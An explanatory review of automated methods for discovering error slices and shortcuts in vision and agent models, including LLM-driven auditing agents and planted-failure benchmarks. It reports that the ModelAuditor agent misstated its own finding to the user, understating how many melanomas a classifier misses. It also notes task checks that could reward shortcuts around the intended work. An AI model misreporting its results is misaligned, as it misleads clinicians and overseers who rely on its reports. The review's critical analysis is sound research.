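HiBug2, by Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), starts by describing the whole dataset. GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image overall, such as "background clutter", and gives every image a value for each attribute. HiBug2 then reports the combinations of values that cover at least ten images and on which the model performs at least 20 points below average.

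This order guarantees that every slice has a description, but it can produce many slices. HiBug2 tested combinations of three attributes on five kinds of bear from ImageNet and reported 1,086 error slices for one classifier and 499 for CLIP. Some of these are probably due to chance. If a model is right on 78% of images, a slice of ten images where the model is no weaker than usual still has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 20 points below that.

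Chen and colleagues also tried to predict failures outside the validation set. They replaced one value in a known error slice with a similar one, or had GPT suggest difficult combinations without information about the model. On the bears, accuracy was 7.6% lower than overall in the slices predicted by the first method and 18.4% lower in those predicted by the second.

A list of attributes can't easily express relations between objects. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't tell you that the bicycle is partly hidden by a person. This matters in object detection, where a model has to find and box each object in a picture, because failures often depend on what is next to the object. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses whole phrases as hypotheses. Some come from a language model's general knowledge of what makes the task hard, and others come from captions of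 particular image regions in the dataset.

To test a hypothesis, GH-ESD gives a vision-language model the location of each object and a yes/no question. If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers, the match is

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, the detector should make more errors as c rises. GH-ESD takes only the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and fits a straight line to the errors within each of many overlapping windows. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. For example, if the error rate rose from 20% at c = 0.6 to 35% at c = 0.9, the slope would be 0.5.

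Taking the steepest of many slopes favours chance patterns, especially since a window may contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation that had to be strong and statistically significant. It separated real slices from false ones about as well as the slope did, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77, so the results do not seem to depend on which measure is used.

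### An expert-annotated benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, GESD, to score such tools on natural failures. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on over 12,000 public photographs and collected the mistakes. Three experienced researchers studied the mistakes and defined 42 slices, half of them for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours assigning the mistakes to slices.

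The score is precision at 10, the share of a tool's ten best-matching examples that really belong to the slice. On detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 scored 0.63. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, of which 74% were related to one of the experts' slices, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, of which 36% were. GH-ESD's slices covered 90% of the experts' slices and HiBug2's covered 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which slices were related, and GH-ESD also used it to write hypotheses, so the judgments may have been biased toward GH-ESD's wording.

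The benchmark is also easier than real data. For every object outside the experts' slices, the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers, so a tool never has to distinguish systematic failures from unrelated mistakes. The benchmark also gives no credit for finding a real failure that the three experts overlooked.

GH-ESD scored 0.62 using only hypotheses from general knowledge and 0.21 using only hypotheses drawn from the dataset. Most of its success therefore came from failures that a well-informed person could have suggested before seeing the data. This is useful for checking known difficulties, but it is weaker evidence that the tool can find surprising ones.

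### Hypotheses from radiology reports

LADDER, by Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to reason about existing sentences written by people or captioning models. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. It retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference, which should describe what the misclassified images lack. GPT-4o receives these sentences but no images, and proposes attributes that the target model may depend on. LADDER then sorts the images by how well they match each attribute and compares the error rates.

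In a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays, this procedure identified the chest drain, the shortcut in the running example. Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of about 98% on patients with a drain and 31% on those without. The size of the gap is uncertain because the same paper also reports 60.3% accuracy on collapsed lungs without a drain. The two no-drain figures may differ because LADDER sorts images using the target model's own features, so X-rays that the model gives low scores for collapsed lung may tend to end up in the "no drain" group.

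LADDER can also use other records. Using the data stored with mammograms, it found a 19.5-point difference in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and a 10-point difference between two ways of encoding brightness in the image files. Image captions would be unlikely to mention age or brightness encoding.

### Failures that the describer cannot name

| Tool | Source of the description | Test | Needs mistakes in the data? |
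|---|---|---|---|
| B2T | Captions of errors | Similarity to errors and to correct answers | Yes |
| SPELUNKA | Captions of all images | Frequency among the top-ranked images | No |
| UNMASK | Language model reading examples | Association with a label, then edits | Some, for screening |
| HiBug2 | Attributes proposed by GPT | Accuracy on each combination | Yes |
| GH-ESD | General knowledge and region captions | Rise in errors with a closer match | Yes |
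| LADDER | Reports, captions or records | Error rate without the attribute | Yes |

A failure described in words can be checked on new photographs, but the description can still be wrong about the cause. Konforti and colleagues warn that the model that produces the description may have biases of its own, which can then appear in the description.

A more basic limit is that tests can only check hypotheses that the describer has proposed. Kim and colleagues expect captioners trained on web images to give uninformative descriptions of medical and satellite images. Even on ordinary photographs, the finer detail depended on the captioner. All five captioners they tried produced "forest" for misclassified waterbirds, but only one produced "rainforest". On chest X-rays, LADDER did better with radiologists' reports than with text from models trained to describe X-rays. It could find the drain because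 radiologists write about drains, but they have less reason to mention a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

UNMASK has a different limitation. Its code can count words and compare lengths but can't easily express a topic or a style. Ravuru and Srivastava ran its discovery stage on RewardBench2, a set of preferences between AI-written answers. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether that part contained no superficial cues or only cues that the code could not express.

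## Audits run by AI agents

Most of the tools that test verbal descriptions follow a fixed sequence. B2T, for example, captions the errors, scores the keywords and stops, even if the best keyword explains only half of the errors. An AI agent (a language model that can run tools and read their output) can keep investigating. It forms a hypothesis, chooses a test and uses the result to revise the hypothesis before choosing the next test.

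*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent for studying vision models. MAIA can find the real photographs that most activate part of a network, generate and edit images, and summarise what a set of images has in common. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) built on this design with SAIA, an agent that also tests its conclusion on new images and starts again if the conclusion fails.

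### One audit by SAIA

SAIA receives a target model and a concept the model is supposed to detect. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that score highest for the concept and list hypotheses about what they share. To test the hypotheses, it writes short programs that generate new images or edit existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and then reads the target model's scores.

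In one audit the target was a teddy bear detector. After testing several hypotheses, SAIA concluded that the detector favoured teddy bears in educational settings. The self-evaluation then went as follows:

1. A separate language model wrote ten requests for images of teddy bears in educational settings, which should score high if the conclusion was right, and ten for teddy bears elsewhere, which should score low.
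2. An image generator produced the images, and the target model scored them.
3. SAIA compared the scores with the predictions. The highest scores went to images of a child interacting with the bear, and not to educational settings in general.
4. SAIA began a new round of experiments with "child interaction" as a hypothesis.

An audit ends when the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, or after ten rounds. Most audits took two to four rounds. SAIA can try again after a failed check, and each check uses only 20 images, so a wrong conclusion could occasionally pass by luck. The conclusion therefore needs a final check on new images.

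### A benchmark of 130 models

Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors, each with a planted dependence on one attribute, so that they could score SAIA against known answers. Each detector combines two existing networks. In a bird detector that depends on beaches, one network detects birds and the other detects beaches. The detector returns the full score for a bird only if there is also a beach, and otherwise reduces it. The 18 types of dependence include colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. One of the teddy bear detectors gives higher scores to teddy bears shown with young people, which fits SAIA's revised hypothesis.

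Given a description of the dependence, a program generates ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. The main measure, predictiveness, is the percentage of these twenty images that score as predicted. SAIA's average predictiveness rose over successive rounds and ended above that of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. It also beat the best of ten such agents run independently, so the gain did not come merely from having more attempts.

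This measure closely resembles the one SAIA uses to check itself, which gives SAIA an advantage. In a more independent test, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependence. It chose SAIA's over a rival's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Li and colleagues also built ten detectors that depend on two attributes. Five responded only when both were present, such as a detector for wooden benches on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes for four of these, and the MAIA-style agent did so for none. The other five responded to either attribute, and SAIA found both for only one of them. For the detector that accepted wooden benches or benches on beaches, SAIA's final description was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". An agent that stops at a good explanation can easily miss a second shortcut.

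The benchmark is easier than a search for an unknown shortcut. For most of the planted attributes, the second network works from a short text description, so the answer can be expressed in a phrase. SAIA's instructions also list kinds of bias to consider, including settings, demographics and lighting, and include two sample answers, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches. The benchmark includes preferences for white objects and for beaches, so SAIA had strong hints about what to look for.

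### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, a detector trained for autonomous driving. They collected real photographs with and without each attribute to check SAIA's conclusions. The table shows average scores.

| Model and concept | Attribute SAIA reported | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
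| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences went in the predicted direction on real photographs, but CLIP's shrank. The gap for a fifth concept, CLIP's "wine glass", fell from 0.06 to 0.01. The pedestrian result would matter most in practice, since a car has to detect people who cross outside crosswalks. But these pedestrians may also be smaller or partly hidden, so editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a stronger test.

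Li and colleagues let the user decide which of these are faults. Some may not be faults, since a classroom, for instance, is reasonable evidence that an adult is a teacher.

### What the auditor expects to find

Some of the benchmark's detectors, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, have dependences that contradict common associations. SAIA's descriptions of these "counterfactual" models were less predictive than those of models with stereotypical dependences, although they still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that learned associations in the agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, limit which hypotheses it generates and may bias how it tests them. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding unknown shortcuts, because people are most likely to have missed the surprising ones.

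The image generator can be biased in the same way. The one SAIA used almost always produced a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". The researchers took a tie detector that depends on the wearer being a man and controlled how often "a person" in SAIA's requests became "a man" or "a woman". SAIA found the dependence at every setting, but needed more rounds when most of the images showed men, presumably because it had few women for comparison. In another test, half of the requests to the generator were blank, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. It could then edit real photographs instead of generating images.

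### Searching a space that people have defined

Listing the possible conditions in advance can make an audit depend less on the agent's expectations. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) had an agent test AirTrack, a system that warns an aircraft of others nearby. They defined five categories of conditions: time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. Choosing one value from each gives 3 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 combinations. For each test, the agent chooses a combination, and a program creates the scene and reports whether AirTrack failed.

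AutoODD uses the test results to build a map of failure probability with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process estimates the value at an untested point from the results at nearby tested points. It also estimates its own uncertainty, which grows with distance from the tested points. AutoODD measures distance between text embeddings, so a failure in heavy rain also raises the estimated failure probability for similar weather. In a set fraction of steps, AutoODD overrides the agent and uses the map to pick the next test. The paper describes this pick in one place as the combination most likely to fail and in another as the most uncertain combination.

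On AirTrack, the agent found many more failures with these overrides than without them, and found them faster than with random overrides. Letting the agent choose when to consult the map worked worse than either kind of override, partly because the agent could repeat tests.

Martin and colleagues also planted failures in a classifier of coloured digits by leaving out some of its training data. AutoODD worked well when the missing data were all the 7s or all the cyan digits, but much less well when they were ten random pairs of digit and colour. They attribute this to the lack of a pattern for the agent to exploit. The map also models each category separately, so it can record that 7s fail, but not that green 3s fail while red 3s and green 4s are fine. Shortcuts often cause failures on such combinations, for example waterbirds on land.

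*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which has a catalogue of 22 image changes, such as altered staining and compression. It first asks the user where the clinical model will be used. Two sub-agents, one proposing and the other criticising, then debate which changes and performance measures suit that setting, and a program runs the tests.

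Kuhn and Buettner told ModelAuditor that rural clinics would use a melanoma classifier with smartphone cameras. The audit found that modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detects, from 0.59 to 0.47. It also found that the classifier was overconfident and did best when the lesion was centred and slightly enlarged. The classifier's AUROC was over 15% lower on photographs from another collection, which had uneven lighting, off-centre lesions and distracting backgrounds. The drop is consistent with the audit, but the photographs differ in too many ways for it to confirm any one cause.

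ModelAuditor also misstated its own result in its summary for the user. It wrote that the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means the classifier misses more than half. Anyone who relies on an agent's report should check it against the underlying numbers.

The catalogue limits what ModelAuditor can find. Changing the brightness or compression of a chest X-ray leaves the chest drain in place, so a model that relies on the drain could pass those tests. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulated changes can never be exhaustive and recommend continuing to monitor models after deployment.

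### An auditor trained to find disagreements

In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) train the auditor instead of giving it instructions. Their system, AuditDM, examines models that answer questions about images. The auditor, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, takes an image and writes a difficult question, an editing command, or a caption from which a generator makes a new image. The target model and a group of reference models then answer.

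The auditor earns a reward of 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the reference answer, and 0 if it doesn't. Training compares several attempts at a time and gives each the advantage

A = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s),

where s is the reward. If two of eight attempts cause a disagreement, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two successful attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so training makes the auditor more likely to write questions like the successful ones.

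Liu and colleagues ran 20,000 attempts against PaliGemma 2, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. Their trained auditor, AuditDM, exposed an error in 91.1% of them, compared with 21.4% for the same system before training. These included errors in reading clocks, comparing sizes and recognising actions. AuditDM also found small edits to irrelevant objects that changed the answers of the 28-billion-parameter version, which suggests it relies on cues unrelated to the question.

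Rewarding disagreement means the researchers don't have to write correct answers, but a disagreement doesn't always mean the target is wrong. The researchers checked 1,000 disagreements by hand and found that the target had failed in 81.3%. In 11.5%, the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, and in 7.2%, the question could not be answered from the image. These results are hard to reconcile with the 91.1% success rate across all attempts, unless the two tests used different kinds of questions. The hand check is probably more reliable, because the higher figure relies largely on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

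Agreement is also a poor proxy for correctness. If the reference models share the target's shortcut, all the models give the same wrong answer, and the auditor gets no reward for finding it. This is likely common, since Neuhaus and colleagues found that several ImageNet classifiers classified graffiti as freight cars. The reward therefore steers AuditDM away from the most widespread shortcuts.

### Retesting the causes of agents' failures

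Some researchers use agents to look for behaviours planted in language models. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for natural failures in AI agents. For example, an agent may fail to deliver a report because the calculation was too hard, or because it finished the calculation but never saved the file. ProbeAgent tries to distinguish such causes in three stages.

First, it builds new tasks from existing benchmarks, each with a program that checks the result. The check must pass the reference solution and fail an agent that does nothing. A separate reviewer then looks for other defects. In 565 of 1,451 construction rounds, the reviewer found that the check would reward a shortcut around the intended work.

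When the target agent fails, a language model proposes a cause. ProbeAgent then writes "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. If an agent forgot to save a spreadsheet analysis, a sibling might require the results of a database query. The cause counts as a general behaviour of the agent if at least three siblings are tested and the same mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them.

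ProbeAgent groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group, which must fit every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. They collected 1,244 failures in 565 groups and obtained valid descriptions for 536 of the groups.

Two people judged whether descriptions fit 30 failures, seeing each failure once with its assigned description and once with a similar description from another group. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. In a larger automated test, a language model matched new failures to descriptions, and a second comparison confirmed 88.5% of the matches. The same model made both judgments, and the 88.5% excludes failures that it matched to no description.

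These figures show that the descriptions fit the failures, but not that the proposed causes are right. The sibling tasks test that more directly, and the results were much weaker:

| Result of retesting | Causes |
|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Never recurred | 48 |
| Too few siblings tested | 25 |
| **Total** | **119** |

About half of the 94 causes with enough siblings never recurred in the retests. The explanation may have been wrong, or the mistake may have been specific to the original task or due to chance. Without the retests, these explanations might have looked as convincing as the others. Also, 361 of the 565 groups (64%) contain only one failure, so most of the "shared" patterns are based on a single example.

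### Confirmation bias

An auditor that tests only cases that fit its hypothesis may never discover that the hypothesis is wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models for this habit, using a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The hidden rule in the original experiment was any three increasing numbers. Participants were told that 2-4-6 fit the rule and proposed other triples to work out what it was. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8-10-12 would be told "yes". Trying 1-2-3 would also get a "yes", but it would show that the guess was too narrow.

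The language models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B, reasoning at length before answering, tried 14 triples that contradicted its guess for every 100 that fitted it, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 66 for every 100 and found the rule in 73% of games. Among the models that reasoned at length, instructions to consider opposites or a complementary rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

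An agent auditing a bench detector could make the same mistake. If it suspects that the detector depends on beaches and generates only images of wooden benches on beaches, the scores will be high even if the detector responds to the wood. SAIA's self-evaluation requires it to include images that should score low, and Li and colleagues credit this requirement for SAIA's success with detectors that need two attributes. But the agent can still fail to consider wood.

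Newer models differ widely in confirmation bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured a confirmation effect of 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol but detected none in Claude Opus 5. ProbeAgent uses GPT-5.6 Sol to propose causes, build and review the tasks, and judge whether a mistake recurred. The bias might not carry over from web search to these jobs, but if it does, it would affect the steps that check the proposed causes as well as the proposals themselves.

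### Cost

The simpler tools are cheap enough that a different model can do the checks or repeat the whole audit. A full ten rounds of SAIA cost about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes, and ModelAuditor costs under $0.50 and takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop. AuditDM needs much more computing, as training one auditor took 29 hours on 16 data-centre chips. ProbeAgent has to run the target agent on every task, and across 936 of these runs the target agents alone processed 365 million input tokens (word fragments).

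## Controlled tests with planted failure slices

If a tool reports no error slices, either the model has none or the tool missed them. To measure how often tools miss slices, researchers train models with faults they chose in advance and count how many each tool finds.

### How researchers plant a slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large collection of such models to test Domino. They started from datasets whose annotations already divide the examples into subgroups, and planted three types of slice:

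- For a rare slice, they removed most examples of one subclass, so that it made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- For a slice with wrong labels, they gave 1% to 30% of a subclass the wrong label.
- For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the label had a correlation α of 0.2 to 0.8 with some other feature.

To get a chosen correlation in n examples, of which n_y have the label and n_c have the feature, the number that have both must be

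n_both = α(n − 1)s_y s_c + n_y n_c / n,

where s_y and s_c are the standard deviations of the label and the feature, each coded as 0 or 1. Take 1,000 X-rays, of which half show a collapsed lung and half show a drain. Both standard deviations are about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.6 requires about 400 X-rays with both. The planted slice is the 200 X-rays where the two disagree: 100 collapsed lungs without a drain and 100 healthy lungs with one.

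A model trained to fail on a planted slice may also fail on slices that nobody planted, and a tool that correctly reported one of those would get no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated models, whose predictions are drawn at random. On natural images, these predictions are right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% elsewhere, so other coherent error slices are unlikely.

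### How a tool is scored

The simplest score is again precision at 10, here the share of a group's ten top-ranked members that belong to the planted slice. If the tool returns several groups, the score is taken from the group that best matches the slice.

A method can return ten images that all belong to the planted slice and still mislead the user. Plumb and colleagues point to a published Domino result in which the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but the images returned were all of men wearing glasses. A user might wrongly conclude that the model has a gender bias.

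Plumb and colleagues therefore also measure how much of each slice a tool recovers. For a returned group G and a planted slice Ψ, precision is

BP(G, Ψ) = |G ∩ Ψ| / |G|.

The group belongs to the slice if its precision is at least λ_p. If U is the union of all returned groups that belong to Ψ, recall is

BR(Ψ) = |U ∩ Ψ| / |Ψ|,

and the tool has found the slice if recall is at least λ_r. Groups can count together because a user who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. With M planted slices and K returned groups, the two overall scores are

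discovery rate = (planted slices found) / M,

false discovery rate = (returned groups that belong to no planted slice) / K.

Suppose a model has two planted slices of 100 images each, and the thresholds for precision and coverage are both 0.8. A tool returns three groups of images. Groups A and B each contain 45 images from the first slice and 5 other images, and no image is in both groups. Each group has a precision of 0.9, and together they cover 90% of the first slice, so the tool has found that slice. Group C contains 60 images from the second slice and 40 others. Its precision is only 0.6, so it doesn't count as a match for either slice. The discovery rate is 1/2 because the tool found one of the two slices, and the false discovery rate is 1/3 because one of the three groups matches neither slice.

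Plumb and colleagues use a more lenient calculation than this formula for their published false discovery rates. They count false groups only until they reach the point in a tool's list where it achieves its discovery rate, so group C would not count as a false discovery if it came last. They also leave out models for which the tool found nothing.

### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 trained models: 984 for natural images, 221 for chest X-rays and 30 for EEG recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools.

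The paper's abstract also states that Domino gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. The detailed results cover only natural images, where Domino's top-ranked phrase was the right name or a synonym in 34.7% of the settings with a rare slice, 41.0% of those with a correlation slice and 39.0% of those with wrong labels. Weighted by the number of settings, these average about 39%, so it is unclear how the 35% was calculated. Either figure is far above chance, since Domino ranked thousands of phrases. The right name was among the top ten for about half of the slices.

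Rare slices were generally harder to find than the other two types, and weakly planted slices were harder than strong ones. For correlation slices, sorting examples by true and predicted label beat Domino's clustering. When a model relies heavily on drains, most of its false alarms are healthy lungs with drains, so almost any ten of them will score well, although a person would still have to notice the drains.

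### SpotCheck

Each of these models had only one planted slice, according to Plumb and colleagues. Their own test, SpotCheck, uses artificial images of simple shapes and plants up to three slices per model. The target model must detect whether an image contains a square. Six to eight features vary, such as the colour of the square, the presence of a circle and the texture of the background. Five to seven of these define each planted slice, which might consist of images with a speckled background, a small orange square and a blue circle.

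To plant a slice, Plumb and colleagues gave every training image in it the wrong label, while keeping the test labels correct. The models were almost always wrong inside the planted slices and about 99% accurate outside them, which rules out other large error slices. Any group that matches no planted slice is therefore a false discovery. Plumb and colleagues also made any two slices in a model differ in at least two features, because slices that differ in only one could merge into a region with several equally correct descriptions.

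They ran four tools on 100 such combinations of dataset, slices and model, and let each tool return ten groups. They then repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a public collection with labelled objects. The target model had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture in these photographs, and the planted slices were categories such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". A smaller test used bird photographs from OpenImages.

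| Tool | SpotCheck: discovery rate | SpotCheck: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| *Thresholds (precision, recall)* | *0.8, 0.8* | *0.8, 0.8* | *0.5, 0.5* | *0.5, 0.3* |

The rates on photographs are lower even though the thresholds are looser. On COCO, a group could count as a match even if half its images were outside the slice, and the best tool still missed more than half of the planted slices. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is uncertain because each rate has a standard error of 0.05.

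The COCO results also exclude 25 of the 90 models that Plumb and colleagues trained. They planted faults by mislabelling training images, and kept a model only if its recall was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted slice than outside it. Of the 30 models with one planted slice, 26 met this criterion, compared with 19 of the 30 with three. Narrow slices such as "elephants with people" were also less likely to remain in the sample when a model had several slices. The remaining models are therefore an easier sample than the original 90.

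The choice of embedding explains part of the change in rankings. When Domino used the target model's own embeddings instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80. CLIP was trained on web images, so it probably represents photographs better than artificial shapes.

### What makes a slice harder to find

All four tools did worse when a model had more planted slices. In the main COCO test, the number and narrowness of slices varied together, so Plumb and colleagues ran two further sets of COCO models, each varying one factor while holding the other constant. Increasing the number of slices and making them narrower each still made discovery harder. Domino beat PlaneSpot when there was a single broad slice, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several.

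Tools often failed because they merged two planted slices into one group. Of the images in slices that PlaneSpot missed on SpotCheck, 57% were in merged groups and 42% were in groups with too many ordinary images. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten of the worst cases of merging. In eight of them, the clustering algorithm had merged slices that they could easily see as separate clusters in PlaneSpot's two-dimensional embedding.

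Each extra feature in a SpotCheck definition roughly halves the slice, so a slice defined by seven features has about a quarter as many images as one defined by five. Every tool except Spotlight found fewer of these narrower slices. All four tools were also less likely to find slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

The tools' settings also had a large effect. Plumb and colleagues chose them using 20 extra models with known slices.

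| Tool | Setting | Discovery rate at different values |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the tree | 0.07 at 3, 0.48 at 11 |
| Spotlight | Minimum share of the data | 0.49 at 0.5%, 0.88 at 1% and 2%, 0.48 at 4% |
| Domino | Weight of errors, γ | 0.48 at 5, 0.72 at 10, 0.60 at 20 |
| PlaneSpot | Weight of confidence, w | 0.57 at 0, 0.95 at 0.025 |

Barlow's original design uses trees at most three levels deep, and these found almost nothing here. Someone auditing a real model has no known slices to tune settings on. Spotlight's two best settings did equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow slices, so if a model has both kinds, a single setting may not find them all.

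### InfEmbed on both benchmarks

InfEmbed, the tool that groups mistakes by their causes in the training data, did better than Domino on most of Domino's own benchmark. Wang and colleagues report these average precisions at 10, with Domino's score first:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
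| EEG | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

InfEmbed's largest gains over Domino were on rare slices in images. It did worse in one setting, EEG recordings with wrong labels, which included only ten models. InfEmbed also uses the training data and the model's internals, which Domino does not.

Wang and colleagues report discovery rates of 0.91 for InfEmbed and 0.85 for PlaneSpot on SpotCheck. The standard error of InfEmbed's rate is 0.09, so the difference is not clear. InfEmbed had the highest false discovery rate of the five tools compared, at 0.15.

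Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of SpotCheck in which only four features varied, so their slices must have had simpler definitions than the original ones. Yet the discovery rates they list for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those Plumb and colleagues published for the harder version. Wang and colleagues may have copied those rates, in which case the comparison favours InfEmbed.

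### CB-SLICE and the labels it uses

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other tools on four datasets with known slices: birds on the wrong background (Waterbirds), celebrity portraits (CelebA), cats outdoors and dogs indoors (MetaShift), and pairs of handwritten digits that the model must add (MNIST-Sum). The table shows precision at 10 on concept bottleneck models that learned the concepts before the classes.

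| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Konforti and colleagues also measured precision over whole groups, not just the top ten images. By that measure, CB-SLICE had a larger lead on Waterbirds, scoring 0.70 to Domino's 0.17. Neither measure shows how much of a planted slice a tool recovered.

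CB-SLICE and HiBug2 had the true concept labels, but Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight did not. CB-SLICE uses the labels to train the target model and to form the slices. HiBug2 received them in place of the descriptions it normally gets from a vision-language model. The concept lists included the cues behind the known slices, such as "forest" and "lake" for Waterbirds and "red" for the digits. The experiment therefore shows how well CB-SLICE works when someone has already listed the relevant cue. But HiBug2 did much worse with the same labels, so the labels alone don't explain CB-SLICE's scores.

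CB-SLICE's task was also easier because it analyzes only the model's mistakes. On Waterbirds, the two known slices make up 5% of the validation images but, based on the published accuracies, about 44% of the mistakes. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this focus on errors explains much of its advantage.

The tools also differed in how many groups they had. For most of the tools other than CB-SLICE, Konforti and colleagues chose the number using a standard measure of cluster separation. This gave Domino two groups on CelebA, though it normally fits 25, while CB-SLICE had 16. Since only the best-matching group counts, a tool with more groups has more chances to score well. The CelebA slices are also puzzling, because the paper lists women with heavy makeup as one of the groups on which the model fails, but its accuracy figures show far more errors on women without lipstick than on women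 with it.

### How realistic planted slices are

It is unlikely that every image in a natural error slice had the wrong label during training. Plumb and colleagues chose this method because the alternatives rarely worked on SpotCheck. In a trial with 50 sets of planted slices, they counted how often the model learned every fault:

| Treatment of the slice in training | Models that learned every fault |
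|---|---|
| Wrong labels on half the images | 36 of 50 |
| Wrong labels on 30% of the images | 5 of 50 |
| No images from the slice at all | 0 of 50 |

The last row shows that the networks performed well on combinations of shapes and colours that were absent from their training data. Real models often do worse on rare kinds of input, so SpotCheck does not reproduce one of the most common natural causes of error slices.

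Mislabelling may also make slices easier to find. A network has to learn to recognise a slice to get every image in it wrong, so its embeddings will probably keep those images together. A model that relies on chest drains misses untreated patients because they have no drain, so it does not need to recognise them as a group. If mislabelling does have this effect, SpotCheck may favour tools that use the target model's own embeddings, such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight. Domino's gain from switching to those embeddings fits this explanation, but it could equally come from CLIP's weakness on artificial shapes.

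A slice is also easier to find when the model does much worse on it. SpotCheck models get nearly everything right outside the planted slices and nearly everything wrong inside them, so almost every mistake comes from a planted slice. In a natural slice, accuracy may be only 10 points lower than elsewhere, and its mistakes are mixed with many unrelated ones.

The rare and correlation slices of Eyuboglu and colleagues are closer to natural faults because the labels stay correct. But the slices come from existing annotations, so each is a category somebody already thought to record. None of these benchmarks can measure how well tools find slices that nobody would have thought to annotate.

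### Why nobody can count false discoveries on real data

Plumb and colleagues give no false discovery rates for COCO. To count a reported group as false, they would need a complete list of the model's error slices, but they know only the ones they planted. A group that matches none of these could be a chance collection of mistakes or a real failure slice that no one planted. In CB-SLICE's results, for example, one group that matched no known slice contained digit pairs in which the model misread a 3 as a 2. Konforti and colleagues could assess such groups only by looking at them.

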